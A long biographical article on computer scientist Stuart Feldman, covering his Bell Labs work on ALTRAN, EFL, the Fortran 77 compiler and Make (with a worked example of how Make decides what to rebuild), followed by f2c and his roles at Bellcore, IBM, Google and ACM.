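# Stuart Feldman: a career from Bell Labs and Make to Schmidt Sciences

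## Education and work at Bell Labs, 1965 to 1984

Stuart Feldman is an American computer scientist best known for writing Make, a program that rebuilds software after a programmer has changed part of it. He worked at Bell Labs, Bellcore, IBM and Google. From 2006 to 2008 he was president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the international society of computing researchers and professionals. He now heads Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that funds scientific research, including work on the safety of artificial intelligence.

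Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell telephone system in the United States. Shortly before the system broke up in 1984, Bell Labs employed twenty-five thousand people at twenty locations, according to American Heritage's *Bell Labs* (2026). It worked mainly on telephone equipment but also did basic research, and a small group at Murray Hill, New Jersey, worked on computing. Two members of that group, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, began Unix in 1969. Unix is an operating system, the software that manages a computer's files, devices and running programs. Its designers built it from small programs that users can combine.

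Much of Feldman's work there concerned compilers, which translate the source code a programmer writes, in a language such as Fortran or C, into machine instructions that a processor can run. Large programs consist of many source files, and the compiler turns each one into an object file, which contains machine code but lacks the addresses of anything in the other files. Linking, which Bell Labs programmers usually called loading, joins the object files and fills in the addresses to produce a program that runs. On Unix, the command `f77 main.f plot.c` compiled a Fortran file and a C file and linked the results into one program.

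The fullest account of Feldman's early career is an interview that the historian Michael Mahoney recorded on 20 September 1989, one of thirteen in Mahoney's *An Oral History of Unix* (2016). The transcript, *Interview with Stu Feldman* (1989), is rough. The typist wrote "cellular labs" for "Bell Labs" and "Kent" for Ken Thompson, and some words are missing. Feldman warned Mahoney that the account was the twenty-year-old memory of someone "who wasn't watching very carefully".

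### Training and summer jobs

Feldman took his first computer course in eighth grade, at eleven or twelve, in a Columbia University programme for school pupils that the National Science Foundation sponsored. The pupils had no computers to use, but he liked the course enough to drop chemistry, his previous scientific interest. At a careers day at his school, he met Stan Brown, a department head in mathematics at Bell Labs. The Labs tried to hire him at once, but child labour laws prevented it. He started there in the summer of 1965, at sixteen, after his first year at Princeton, and over the next eight years he returned for summer jobs, term-time work and consulting.

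Feldman majored in astrophysics at Princeton, where he took one graduate course related to computing. He learned the rest "informally in the gutter", mostly by talking to people at the university's computer centre at three in the morning. At MIT he sat in on a graduate seminar given by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two early researchers in artificial intelligence. The transcript gives its subject as "perceptions", but it was almost certainly perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Feldman recalled that Papert arrived each Monday night with a new false theorem, which the class had to repair or replace. Feldman found this amusing, but he thought of himself as a programmer and not a theorist.

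Feldman received his doctorate from MIT's mathematics department in 1973. His thesis was *On a driving mechanism for galactic spirals*, and he said it contained essentially no computing.

Bell Labs had meanwhile given Feldman systems work that few undergraduates would have got. From 1965 to 1969, the Labs worked with MIT and General Electric to develop Multics, a large operating system for many simultaneous users. Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen described it in *Multics* as the prototype of a "computer utility". Feldman specified part of its input/output system, the software through which programs read from and write to terminals, printers and other devices. In his junior year, the Labs put a terminal in Princeton's computer centre for him, with a dedicated line to MIT. He believed it was the university's first time-sharing terminal. He was paid about three dollars an hour, far less than the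 equipment cost.

Writing specifications was a large part of the Multics project in those years. The design manual grew to about 3,000 pages, and every section went through serious peer review, according to *Early Multics Development and the MSPM*. Feldman said he had no background for the job, "but of course neither did anyone else in the world". He did not think his portion survived into the final system, though intermediate versions included it.

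Brown had originally brought Feldman in to work on ALTRAN, a language for calculating with algebraic formulas rather than numbers. It handled rational functions (one polynomial divided by another), so it could reduce (x² − y²)/(x − y) to x + y without knowing the value of x or y. Feldman said he wrote its first mathematics and execution library, the routines that carry out such operations while a program runs. A. D. Hall and Stephen Johnson also worked on the polynomial and rational function routines in the 1971 system, for which Hall wrote the interpreter and Ritchie wrote the translator. *The Altran system for rational function manipulation* records that the team put considerable effort into keeping the system independent of any one machine. Feldman and Julia Ho later added a package that turned ALTRAN's formulas into Fortran subroutines for computing numerical values.

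### Was he one of the creators of Unix?

Feldman was probably not in the original group that created Unix, although short biographies often place him there. *Famous Nerds #19 (cont)*, a university teaching slide, lists him as a member of the development team, but it also puts his doctorate about ten years too early. When Unix began in 1969, Feldman was a student who visited the Labs at Christmas and in the summer. He joined full-time in September 1973 and started out on another operating system, GECOS. He later asked for a login on Unix because it looked like a more enjoyable place to work. He recalled that it was then running on a PDP-11/20, a small computer with a disk of five or ten megabytes.

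Feldman saw some of the beginnings of Unix. In the late 1960s he heard Thompson speculate over lunch about better ways to build a time-sharing system than Multics, though those ideas were unrelated to how Unix later worked. He also saw a space game running in a closet at the Labs, and he believed that Thompson built the first pieces of Unix because he was tired of writing that game without supporting software. But Feldman told Mahoney that he followed all this "only peripherally". He could recall no discussion of the Unix file system, a central part of the design, and said it "just happened between visits".

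Feldman's memory of other people's roles needs to be treated with some care. He called Thompson and Ritchie "extremely peripheral" to Multics, but Doug McIlroy, a senior colleague, said in *Interview with M.D. McIlroy* that both were on the project from the time Bell Labs joined it. Ritchie (1994) partly supports Feldman in *BTL leaves Multics*, where Ritchie says that he worked on Multics part-time in 1966 and 1967 and was not sure that he helped much. Feldman is easier to believe about his own position, because the dates are consistent with his account. The oral history project's *Summary of the Stu Feldman Transcript (September 20, 1989)* argues that he was understating his role, and for the later 1970s that seems fair, since Make and his Fortran compiler became standard parts of Unix. He was an early user who wrote important tools for the system, and he joined the staff about four years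 after its creators had started work on it.

### EFL and the Fortran 77 compiler

Apart from Make, most of what Feldman wrote in the 1970s involved Fortran, then the usual language for scientific calculation. He had many friends among the Labs' numerical analysts, who depended on it. He said he could dream in Fortran, but he also called it "a completely disreputable language".

EFL was a programming language that compiled to standard Fortran. Hall designed the first version and wrote a preliminary compiler, and Feldman then extended the language and wrote a full compiler in C. In *The Programming Language EFL*, Feldman (1979) explained that EFL programs were portable because Fortran and its libraries were available almost everywhere. The language descended from Ratfor, a preprocessor by Brian Kernighan that gave Fortran better loops and conditions. Most such preprocessors added only those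 features and left everything else to the Fortran compiler, but Feldman (1978) stressed that EFL was a well-defined language with its own data types and a compiler meant to catch every syntax error.

One of Feldman's EFL examples multiplies two matrices. Its innermost line, `c(i,j) += a(i,k) * b(k,j)`, adds a product to a running total. Fortran has no such shorthand, so the compiler expanded the line to `c(i,j) = c(i,j)+a(i,k)*b(k,j)`. It also replaced EFL's braces with the numbered statements that Fortran loops required. To make the result readable, it indented the code and kept the programmer's variable names where it could.

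EFL could not go far beyond what Fortran could express. Names that several procedures shared had to fit into six characters. Procedures could not call themselves, so a routine to print a tree-shaped formula needed a hand-built stack to keep track of its place. The same routine takes a few lines in a language that allows procedures to call themselves. Fortran also lacked pointers, variables that hold the location of other data, and Feldman called this its "most grievous problem". He described his own compiler to Mahoney as a real mess internally, with some clever things in it.

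The Fortran 77 compiler grew out of a plan to buy a new machine. The group wanted something other than a PDP-11, partly to try moving Unix to different hardware and partly to give the numerical analysts a computer. The Fortran that Thompson had put together for Unix was slow and tied to the PDP-11, so Feldman said he would write a new one. He knew the coming standard well because he had complained about the first draft and become a consultant to its committee as a result. He refused to write the input/output library, which he expected to be awful, and Peter Weinberger agreed to do it.

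Feldman had to write only half of a new Fortran compiler because he could reuse the other half of an existing C compiler. The C compilers at the Labs worked in two main passes. The first read and checked the source code, then wrote out intermediate code, a simpler notation for what the program does. The second, the code generator, turned that notation into instructions for a particular processor. Feldman wrote a new first pass for Fortran that produced the same intermediate code as the C compiler's first pass, so the existing code generator could translate it. *A Portable Fortran 77 Compiler* (Feldman and Weinberger, 1978) reported that the new pass worked with both families of C compiler then in use at the Labs, Ritchie's for the PDP-11 and Johnson's portable one. Some users took this to mean that the compiler translated Fortran into C. In *Fortran to C translator*, Stewart, a Bell Labs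 engineer, corrected one of them, explaining that it produced the code passed between the two halves of a C compiler, which is not C source.

The main gain was portability, because Fortran needed only small changes to run on any machine that already had a C compiler. Feldman thought the first version ran on an Interdata computer. He took a month to move it back to the PDP-11 and four or five days to move it to the VAX, a newer and larger machine.

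Programmers could also mix the two languages, because Fortran and C procedures could now call each other. To do so, they had to know that the compiler added an underscore to the name of each Fortran procedure to avoid clashes with C names, and that Fortran passed the address of every argument instead of its value, plus the length of each character string. They also had to remember that array indices start at 1 by default in Fortran and at 0 in C, and that Fortran stores a table column by column while C stores it row by row.

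Feldman and Weinberger believed theirs was the first complete Fortran 77 system. The language became an American standard on 3 April 1978, and their paper is dated 1 August. In 1989 Feldman still believed their system was first, but he mentioned an argument about who had written the one just before, and he had never looked up the date. The paper also lists three ways their system broke the standard. One was that format codes for moving backwards within a record failed on devices such as terminals. Feldman and Weinberger invited anyone who could make a case for using these codes to contact them.

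Eleven years later, Feldman called it "a lousy compiler". He said people still used it because it came with Unix and the alternatives cost money. It was also essentially correct, with only occasional small bugs.

### How projects started

Feldman wrote the Fortran compiler without being ordered to, though one manager had suggested that somebody should write one. Most of his projects began similarly, often at lunch. The computing researchers ate in two shifts, and anyone could join either. The default table filled from about 11:15, and the one o'clock table drew the systems programmers, half of whom were eating breakfast. Make also grew out of a lunchtime conversation. In *Oral History of Malcolm Douglas (Doug) McIlroy* (Brock, 2019), McIlroy describes a similar experience. The mathematician Richard Hamming asked at lunch whether a computer could construct crossword puzzles, and McIlroy wrote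 a program for word squares that ran in the background for two and a half months.

Managers would point to interesting projects, and Feldman would look at them "and decide whether I cared or not". But they insisted that researchers give talks, in alphabetical order, on Tuesdays at two as he remembered it. The audience attacked the speakers as they spoke, and Sam Morgan, the director, once called everyone together to ask them to be nicer. Feldman liked the arguments. By custom, whoever last changed a program owned it, so the unpopular mail program kept passing to new arrivals who thought they could fix it. The system changed constantly. More than once, Ritchie installed something new and the C compiler broke at two in the morning, when Feldman was its only user. It worked again by half past two.

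Feldman said he saw little of the politics around his group. He believed it was under pressure to shrink after Multics, and he was one of its last hires for many years. He had no idea how the managers held it together. He chose his own projects, but management moved him between departments, once without notice to solve a staffing problem unrelated to him.

When Mahoney asked whether his interests had a pattern, Feldman replied, "If there's one theme in everything I've been interested in it's been glue." He meant connecting tools and pasting over other people's errors, or using one technology to solve problems caused by another. EFL made Fortran look like C, and the Fortran 77 compiler connected Fortran to Unix through a C code generator. Feldman said Make was a response to the fact that the Unix command language didn't keep track of what a programmer was doing. The description fits these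 tools better than it fits his earlier work on Multics and ALTRAN, which he did as a student on projects that others had begun.

He stayed in the same research centre, apart from a year at Berkeley, until the break-up of the Bell System, when he left for Bellcore. He had tried for years to hand the Fortran compiler over to the company's Unix support group and kept a long list of the attempts, but he said he fully got rid of it only by leaving the company.

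## Make: how it began, how it works and where it falls short

Make grew out of a favour to a colleague in materials science. In *Interview with Stu Feldman*, Feldman recalled a lunchtime complaint, probably around 1975, about a program that ran slowly on a computer at Holmdel, another Bell Labs site, and gave bad answers. Without having seen the program, he offered to rewrite it in a day or two. It turned out to be 750 lines of PL/I, an IBM programming language, and one of the worst programs he had ever read. He translated it into Ratfor, the Fortran preprocessor, and then found that its numerical method could not have worked. He ended up writing three or four thousand lines of Ratfor, which helped calibrate a device that Western Electric, the Bell System's manufacturer, used to measure film thickness by scattering beta rays.

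The work took months, and Feldman repeatedly corrected a source file but forgot to compile it. The object file still held the old code, so the program still failed, and he went on hunting for a bug he had already fixed. To avoid this, he recompiled everything in the background when he went home for dinner at about six, which took the whole drive and meal.

Then Stephen Johnson stormed into Feldman's office, having wasted a morning debugging a correct program for the same reason. Johnson was the author of Yacc, a tool that generates the part of a compiler that analyses grammar. In a second account of the visit, given to Eric Raymond for *The Art of Unix Programming* (2003), Feldman said he had lost part of the previous evening to the same problem. The two men began with an elaborate idea for a dependency analyser and cut it down to a much simpler one, which Feldman wrote that weekend. He rewrote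 it a week or two later to add macros, named pieces of text that a makefile can reuse. He woke at three in the morning with the idea for macros and programmed it at once, though he thought he might have done it better after some sleep.

The date of Make's first version is uncertain by about a year. Feldman wrote in *Make* (1979) that Unix systems had used the program since 1975. In 1989 he told Mahoney "around 1976, give or take one", and reference works often date an early version to April 1976. The 1979 statement is closer to the event, and a first version late in 1975 would fit both of Feldman's dates. He published the paper only because somebody asked if he would like to turn an internal report into an article for *Software: Practice and Experience*.

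### How Make decides what to run

That internal report, dated 15 August 1978, explains the program in eight pages. A makefile entry gives the name of a target, then a colon, then the target's dependencies. The commands that build the target follow on separate lines, each starting with a tab. Together the entries describe a graph in which every target points to the files it needs. As Feldman (1978), in *Make*, explained, the program combines this graph with the modification times that the file system keeps and with some built-in rules. It then works as follows:

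1. Make reads the makefile and records the targets, dependencies, commands and macros.
2. It starts with the target that the user typed. If the user typed only `make`, it starts with the first target in the file.
3. Before checking that target, it goes through each of its dependencies, and the dependencies of those, until it reaches files that depend on nothing else. Programmers call this a depth-first search, because it follows each branch of the graph to the end before starting the next.
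4. On the way back, it compares times. A target is stale if it does not exist, or if any of its dependencies has a later modification time than the target has.
5. Make runs the commands for a stale target and leaves a current one alone. It then uses the target's new modification time to check whatever depends on that target.

Because of the last step, a change spreads upwards through the graph. A newly compiled object file is newer than the program that contains it, so Make links the program again. Make normally stops if a command reports an error, and it also stops if it needs a missing file and has no rule for creating it.

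Some targets are not files. A programmer can write an entry called `cleanup` whose commands delete old object files. Because no file named `cleanup` exists, Make runs the commands every time somebody types `make cleanup`.

Suffix rules spare programmers from writing out obvious steps. If Make needs `x.o` and finds `x.c`, it runs the C compiler on `x.c` without any instruction in the makefile. The 1978 version had similar rules for Fortran, Ratfor, EFL and assembly language. It also had rules for the input files of Yacc and its companion tool Lex, which generates code for splitting text into words and symbols. Make tried the suffixes in a fixed order and used the first one that had both a file and a rule. Users could add their own suffixes and rules.

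Macros also save repetition. After the line `OBJECTS = x.o y.o z.o`, a makefile can refer to all three object files as `$(OBJECTS)`. A definition on the command line overrides the one in the makefile, so `make CC=newcc` uses a different C compiler without editing the makefile. Make sets a few macros itself, including `$?`, which holds the names of the dependencies that are newer than the target. Feldman used it to print only the source files that had changed since his last printout, which he tracked with the timestamp of an empty file called `print`.

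Feldman used Make to maintain Make itself. Given only the source files and the makefile, Make ran Yacc on its own grammar, compiled seven C files and linked them into a 19,580-byte program. The makefile did not have to spell out the compilation commands.

### The example of `prog`

The report's main example is a program called `prog`, which comes from three C files, `x.c`, `y.c` and `z.c`. The first two share some declarations in a file named `defs`, and each contains a line that tells the compiler to include it. With a macro for the object files, the makefile takes four lines:

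```
OBJECTS = x.o y.o z.o
prog : $(OBJECTS)
	cc $(OBJECTS) -lS -o prog
x.o y.o : defs
```

The second and third lines make `prog` depend on the three object files and give the command that links them with a standard library. The last line adds `defs` as a dependency of `x.o` and `y.o`. A suffix rule connects each object file to its C file.

Suppose that a programmer builds `prog` at ten in the morning, edits `defs` at 11:00 and runs Make at 11:05, then edits `y.c` at 12:00 and runs Make again at 12:05. If each command takes a minute, the modification times are:

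| File | First build | After the edit to `defs` | After the edit to `y.c` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `defs` | 9:00 | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| `x.c` | 9:05 | 9:05 | 9:05 |
| `y.c` | 9:10 | 9:10 | 12:00 |
| `z.c` | 9:15 | 9:15 | 9:15 |
| `x.o` | 10:00 | 11:05 | 11:05 |
| `y.o` | 10:01 | 11:06 | 12:05 |
| `z.o` | 10:02 | 10:02 | 10:02 |
| `prog` | 10:03 | 11:07 | 12:06 |

At 11:05, Make starts from `prog` and checks `x.o`, which dates from 10:00. Its dependency `defs` was edited at 11:00, so Make compiles `x.c`. It compiles `y.c` for the same reason. The file `z.o` depends only on `z.c`, which is older, so Make does not rebuild it. Two object files are now newer than `prog`, which dates from 10:03, so Make links the program again.

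At 12:05, `x.o` is newer than both `x.c` and `defs`, and `z.o` is still current. Only `y.o` is older than its source file, so Make compiles `y.c` and links `prog`. If the programmer typed `make` a third time, Make would report that everything was up to date and stop.

Feldman warned that beginners tended to misread what "depends on" means in Make. The object file `x.o` depends on `defs` because it is compiled from both `x.c` and `defs`. The source file `x.c` does not depend on `defs`, because nobody has to do anything to it when `defs` changes.

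### What can go wrong

Make does not read the source files to find out what they include. If the programmer leaves out the line `x.o y.o : defs` and then edits `defs`, Make finds each object file newer than its C file and does nothing except report that `prog` is up to date, which puts the programmer back in Johnson's position. *Nix* (2026), a paper about a more recent build tool, describes the same failure and adds that a new compiler or an upgraded system library can also leave files stale. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) notes that programmers often list the compiler as a dependency for this reason.

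Make also does not detect changes in the commands. Typing `make "CFLAGS=-O"` has the C compiler produce faster code, but only for the files that Make was going to compile anyway. To apply the option everywhere, the programmer first has to delete the object files from earlier builds.

Because Make relies on modification times, it needlessly recompiles a file that has been saved without changes. It can also fail to recompile a file that has changed, which does more harm. Suppose that at 12:10 the programmer in the example undoes the noon edit by restoring the old `y.c` from a backup, with its original time of 9:10. Because that is earlier than 12:05, the time of `y.o`, Make keeps the object file from the abandoned version. Mokhov and colleagues point out that Make works correctly only if file times never move backwards, and that backup software can break this condition.

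Feldman included a `-t` option, for "touch", that makes stale targets count as up to date by giving them a new modification time without running their commands. He recommended it for changes that were certain to be harmless, such as adding to a shared file a definition that no existing code used yet. But he warned that it "destroys all memory of the previous relationships". If the programmer is wrong about the change, Make has no record that anything still needs compiling.

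Another trap is that Make starts a new shell (the Unix program that interprets typed commands) for every command line. If one line is `cd source`, which moves to another directory, and the next is `cc -c x.c`, the compiler runs in the original directory because the change applied only to the first shell. The usual solution is to put both commands on one line, separated by a semicolon.

Feldman recommended Make for medium-sized projects. He said it did not solve the problems of "describing huge programs" or keeping several versions of the same source.

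### The tab

The rule that command lines must begin with a tab has probably annoyed more people than any of these limits. A tab and a row of spaces look the same on most screens, but Make treats them differently, so a makefile can fail for a reason its author can't see. Raymond called the rule one of "the worst design botches in the history of Unix".

Feldman told Raymond how Make's tab rule came about. Yacc was new and Lex was newer, and he had not tried either, so he used Make as an excuse to learn them. He had trouble with Lex and fell back on a simple pattern, a new line followed by a tab. The makefile in the 1978 report supports his account, since it lists a Yacc grammar for Make's input but no Lex file, only an ordinary C file called `lex.c`.

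Feldman kept the tab because it worked. A few weeks later he had about a dozen users, most of them friends, and did not want to break their makefiles. Changing it then would have slightly inconvenienced a few colleagues, but because he kept it, every later user has had to use it too. In 1989 he gave Mahoney a similar reason for leaving many of the design errors alone, though he put the number of users at fifteen.

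Make's maintainers are still dealing with the rule that command lines start with a tab. The version of Make from GNU, a free software project, is standard on Linux. It lets a makefile choose a different character, but the tab remains the default. According to its release notes, GNU Make has a new warning for lines that begin with a tab but contain an instruction to Make itself rather than a command, and a future version will forbid such lines.

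### From a dozen users to most large software

Make spread to other Unix systems in the company within a few months. The Unix support group decided to use it to build whole releases of the system, and a member of the group brought Feldman a makefile that was giving trouble. The transcript of his interview describes it as a "1500 page make file" and, in the same sentence, as a thirty-page listing. He probably said 1,500 lines, which would fill about thirty pages. Feldman had never used a makefile longer than about a hundred lines and was astonished that Make could handle one that long.

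It could do so partly because Feldman changed how it looked up file names before he sent it out, though he thought the change unnecessary. Make looks up names constantly, and his early version searched a plain list from the beginning each time, so doubling the number of names would have roughly quadrupled the work. He replaced the list with a hash table, which computes from each name where to look for it. He did this out of "pride of craftsmanship" and never pictured a makefile with a thousand names in it.

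Large projects later ran into another problem when they split the build among many makefiles that call one another. Each run of Make then has only part of the dependency graph and can miss a dependency in another part. According to Raymond, the 1997 paper *Recursive Make Considered Harmful* nearly reversed what had been common practice.

In 2003, Feldman won the Software System Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) for Make. ACM's *Software System Award* (2005) describes the $10,000 prize as one for systems with a lasting influence. Thompson and Ritchie had received the first in 1983 for Unix, and later winners included the creators of TCP/IP, the World Wide Web and Java. In its citation, ACM said there was probably no large software system anywhere that had not gone through "a version or offspring of Make". Nobody could check this claim, but it is easier to believe because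 "offspring" includes any later tool that borrowed the idea.

### What newer tools changed

Mokhov and colleagues compared Make with some of those later tools by separating two decisions that every build system makes: what order to do the work in, and whether a given piece of work needs doing. Make works out the order from the makefile before it runs any commands, and decides whether work is needed by comparing files' modification times.

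Make fixes the build order in advance, so the makefile must declare every dependency before the build starts. Mokhov and colleagues give the example of an archive whose contents are listed in a text file that the build itself produces. Make cannot determine what the archive depends on until the build is under way, so programmers have to split the job into phases. Shake, which Mitchell wrote, can read the list during a build, pause work on the archive, bring the listed files up to date and then continue.

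The second difference appears when somebody adds a comment to `x.c`. The compiler ignores comments, so the new `x.o` may be identical to the old one. If it is, Shake does not link `prog` again, which is called early cutoff. Make links `prog` anyway, because `x.o` has a new time. Keeping the old time on `x.o` would avoid the link, but then `x.o` would look older than `x.c`, and Make would compile it again on every run. Shake avoids this by storing two times for each target, one for when it last built the target and one for when the result last changed.

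Bazel, which came out of Google, can also share results between machines. It gives each input file a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If a colleague has already compiled files with the same hashes, Bazel downloads the result instead of recompiling. Make has no such shared store, but it does better than Bazel on one criterion in the comparison because it never runs a task twice in one build. Bazel sometimes has to abandon a task and restart it when it discovers a new dependency.

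Some teams have given up these features. Ranjan, Alfadel and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems*, cite their own earlier finding that 11.62% of projects that adopted Bazel later went back to simpler tools, such as Make or Go Build, the standard tool for the language Go. The usual reasons were that Bazel was hard to maintain, hard for new contributors to learn or a poor fit for some platforms. For the new study, they rebuilt 81 versions of Kubernetes, a large system for running software on clusters of computers, whose developers had switched from Bazel to Go Build in 2021. Bazel took 23 to 39% less time than Go Build for a full build but used 1.8 to 4.5 times as much memory. The study did not time Make, so it cannot show how much build speed a project would lose by returning to it.

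Make is still widely used, though it ranks higher in a sample of projects than in surveys of programmers. Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, drew a random sample of C and C++ projects from GitHub and kept the 148 that human experts could build. Make was the most common build tool, with 62 projects to CMake's 60, and some projects supported more than one tool. In JetBrains' *The State of C++ 2025* (2025), 27% of 1,800 C++ developers said they regularly used makefiles, against 59% for CMake. In a 2026 survey reported in heise's *C++ Developers Use AI More Often, But Remain Skeptical*, the figures were 30.7% for Make and its Microsoft relative nmake, and 81.9% for CMake.

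The difference is not surprising, since the GitHub sample includes projects from as far back as 2008, while the surveys covered developers' current tools. All three sources may also undercount Make, because CMake often generates a makefile that Make then runs.

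## Bellcore, IBM, Google and the ACM presidency

### Bellcore after the break-up of AT&T

Feldman moved from Bell Labs to Bell Communications Research, or Bellcore, when the Bell System was broken up. The system's parent company, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), owned most of the local telephone companies in the United States, the long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and Bell Labs. The US Justice Department sued AT&T under the antitrust laws in 1974, and they settled in 1982. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up the local companies, which became seven independent regional ones, and kept Bell Labs. The regional companies still needed research, engineering and software, so they became joint owners of the new Bellcore, where many of the researchers came from Bell Labs.

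Feldman worked for Bellcore in Morristown, New Jersey, until 1995. He was a research manager there and "the architect for a large new line of software products", according to a biography on Google's management page. The biography, which Google later filed as a court exhibit in *Function Media, L.L.C. v. Google, Inc. et al* (available on Justia), does not name the products. His publications from these years deal with the familiar problems of finding bugs, keeping track of files and getting Fortran to work with C.

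In 1989 he told Mahoney, in *Interview with Stu Feldman*, that Unix had got by with "pretty offensive debuggers". By then he had worked on a better one. In *Igor*, Feldman and Brown (1988) presented a system for debugging by "reversible execution", which lets a programmer return to an earlier point in a program's run. This helps because a program often fails long after the mistake that caused the failure. The programmer can see that a variable has the wrong value but not when it went wrong, and with an ordinary debugger has to restart the program and try to stop it sooner.

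Igor relied on checkpoints, saved copies of the program's state, because many instructions overwrite old values and so can't be run in reverse. *FReD* (2012), a paper on a later reversible debugger, explains that Igor found the last checkpoint before the point the programmer wanted and ran the program forward from there. Suppose a program has run for ten minutes, with a checkpoint saved every minute. To show the program's state at six minutes and twenty seconds, the debugger restores the six-minute checkpoint and runs the program for another twenty seconds.

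Igor could also look for the moment when a condition such as `x>0` became true. According to *FReD*, this worked only if the condition compared one variable with a constant and the program did only one thing at a time. The variable also had to be monotone, meaning that it only rose or only fell. This last limit probably came from the checkpoints. If a monotone `x` is negative at one checkpoint and positive at the next, it must have crossed zero between them. If `x` could rise above zero and fall again between checkpoints, a debugger that compared only the checkpoints would miss the change.

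Three years later, Feldman returned to a problem he had said Make did not solve, handling several versions of the same source. Make can't rebuild an old release unless someone has kept the files it was built from. *Software Configuration Management* (Feldman, 1991), a six-page paper, opens the proceedings of that year's European Software Engineering Conference. Configuration management means recording the versions of every file in a system and which of them belong together in a release.

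### Turning Fortran into C

Feldman was rid of the Fortran 77 compiler when he left Bell Labs, but he was soon involved with it again. In September 1989 he told Mahoney that the compiler had "finally" led to a Fortran-to-C converter, "partly supervised by me, partly supervised by David Gay". Gay still worked at Bell Labs, which now had a different owner from Bellcore, and Feldman called the converter "a rather weird inter-corporate project".

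The program, f2c, became public in January 1990. Someone in an online discussion group had asked whether any Fortran-to-C translator had ever handled a significant body of code. Maimone (1990), in *free fortran to C translator*, replied that the source of f2c was free to all. Mark Maimone, who was at Carnegie Mellon University, and N. L. Schryer of Bell Labs co-wrote a technical report with Feldman and Gay that followed in May, *A Fortran-to-C Converter* (Feldman, Gay and colleagues, 1990). Feldman spoke of supervising the work, so Maimone may have done much of the programming, but the report does not list individual contributions.

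Companies already sold such converters. A Bell Labs abstract, *A Fortran 77 to C Converter*, dismissed them as useless for projects of more than a few hundred lines because they got several lines in every hundred wrong. It said large conversions needed an error rate of about one in a million. Bell Labs had its own converter to present, but the standard was reasonable. At one error in a hundred lines, a library of 50,000 lines would contain 500 mistakes, and somebody would have to find each of them in machine-generated code.

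Feldman's compiler was a good starting point for f2c because it already turned a Fortran program into a parse tree, a diagram of the program's structure, in the form a C compiler would use. The programmers copied the compiler and changed the last step to print the tree as C source.

The report's first full example is a function called `DOT`, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. Its central line in Fortran is `DOT = DOT + X(I)*Y(I)`. In the C version, f2c named the function `dot_`, and the central line became `ret_val += x[i] * y[i];`, where `ret_val` holds the value the function will return. C counts from 0, so `x[1]` would normally be the second item in the list. To make it the first again, f2c put the lines `--y;` and `--x;` before the loop, which move the recorded start of each list back by one place.

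Feldman and colleagues wanted a program to give the same results, to the last bit, no matter which of its parts had gone through f2c and which through the original compiler. This made testing easier, since any difference pointed to an error, but it made the C hard to read. A single Fortran statement that read or wrote data became a series of calls to the old input/output library. The report warned that the output would be "something of a nightmare to maintain as C" and advised users to keep the Fortran and translate it again after every change.

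Some commercial converters instead aimed for C that a programmer could maintain directly, but they generally needed help by hand. Without such help, f2c had converted several large programs, including MINOS, a package for optimisation problems, and Schryer's test of floating-point arithmetic. The test was a demanding case because it depends on the exact order in which a computer evaluates an expression.

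Translation also gave Fortran programmers capabilities that their language lacked. They could run a well-tested program on a machine that had a C compiler but no Fortran compiler, and check it with lint, a C tool that catches calls with the wrong kind or number of arguments. Unlike EFL, f2c also let procedures call themselves.

Feldman and his coauthors called the program "a horror, based on ancient code and hacked unmercifully", and said that users should look only at its output. They kept improving it, and the last revision of the report dates from March 1995, a few months before Feldman left Bellcore.

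### IBM and the Institute for Advanced Commerce

Feldman joined IBM in mid-1995 and stayed for eleven years. His best-known post there was founding director of the Institute for Advanced Commerce, which IBM announced in December 1997, when electronic commerce was new and many companies were still deciding whether to sell online. The biography on Google's page describes the institute's aim only as "creating intellectual leadership in e-commerce". University of Waterloo's *Computing at the Extremes*, the notice for a lecture Feldman gave later, uses the same phrase, and neither source lists any of the institute's projects or results.

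Feldman also wrote about the subject for other computer professionals in *The Changing Face of E-Commerce: Extending the Boundaries of the Possible* (Feldman, 2000), a two-page column for the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*.

A later article, on services in China, Japan, Europe and the United States, gives a better idea of how he thought about business. In its opening lines, in Communications of the ACM's *Author Archives*, Feldman observed that people still treated many services as a craft, with doctors, shopkeepers and programmers each working in their own way. He saw a growing role for analysis and engineering in such work, citing evidence-based medicine, retailers that use marketing science, and software engineering. IBM had a commercial interest in this idea because it sold services on a large scale. The idea also suited Feldman, who had written Make to automate a chore that each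 programmer used to do by hand.

After the institute, Feldman became vice president for Internet technology, responsible for IBM's strategies, standards and policies on the future of the Internet. He also managed a department that built experimental applications. In his last IBM post, as vice president for computer science in IBM Research, he directed long-term research strategy worldwide and ran joint programmes with universities. According to the Google page, he also "influenced national and global computer science policy", but it gives no example. These official biographies are better evidence of his rank and duties than of his achievements, and they do not show which IBM policies were his own work.

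### Google

If Feldman did spend eleven years at IBM, he moved to Google between mid-2006 and mid-2007. Nelson Mattos and Alfred Spector, two other senior IBM researchers, also moved to Google in 2007. Mattos took charge of engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Spector took charge of research across the company.

At Google, Feldman was a vice president of engineering, responsible for engineering at the company's offices in the eastern half of the Americas. People often shorten this region to "East Coast", and Wikipedia's article on him mistakenly attaches the title to IBM. Google's management page lists him among its engineering vice presidents, next to Andy Rubin, who ran Android. The page is not entirely reliable, since it mentions an honour that another engineer received in 2009 but still calls Feldman president of ACM, a post he had left in June 2008.

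The University of Waterloo notice, which correctly calls him past president, describes a somewhat larger job. By then his offices had projects in most of the company's main areas, and he had "executive responsibility for several important Google products". The notice does not name the products, so it is hard to connect Feldman with any particular one.

His lecture at Waterloo was about computing at the limits of technology. He argued in its abstract that general-purpose solutions fail there and that designers have to choose what to give up. Engineers had spent decades studying one extreme, traditional scientific calculation on supercomputers, and had built specialised machines for it. Tiny devices, large businesses and life-critical systems each had their own requirements. Feldman planned to concentrate on a newer case, computing with enormous amounts of data, which was Google's speciality.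 Waterloo also gave him an honorary Doctor of Mathematics, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman*.

Feldman's departure date from Google is less clear than his arrival date. He later worked for Eric Schmidt, who was Google's chief executive when Feldman joined.

### President of ACM

Feldman joined ACM in about 1968, the year he finished at Princeton. He became its vice president in 2004, while at IBM. A photograph in ACM's *Membernet Home* shows him at that year's awards banquet, which he attended as both the new vice president and the winner of the award for Make.

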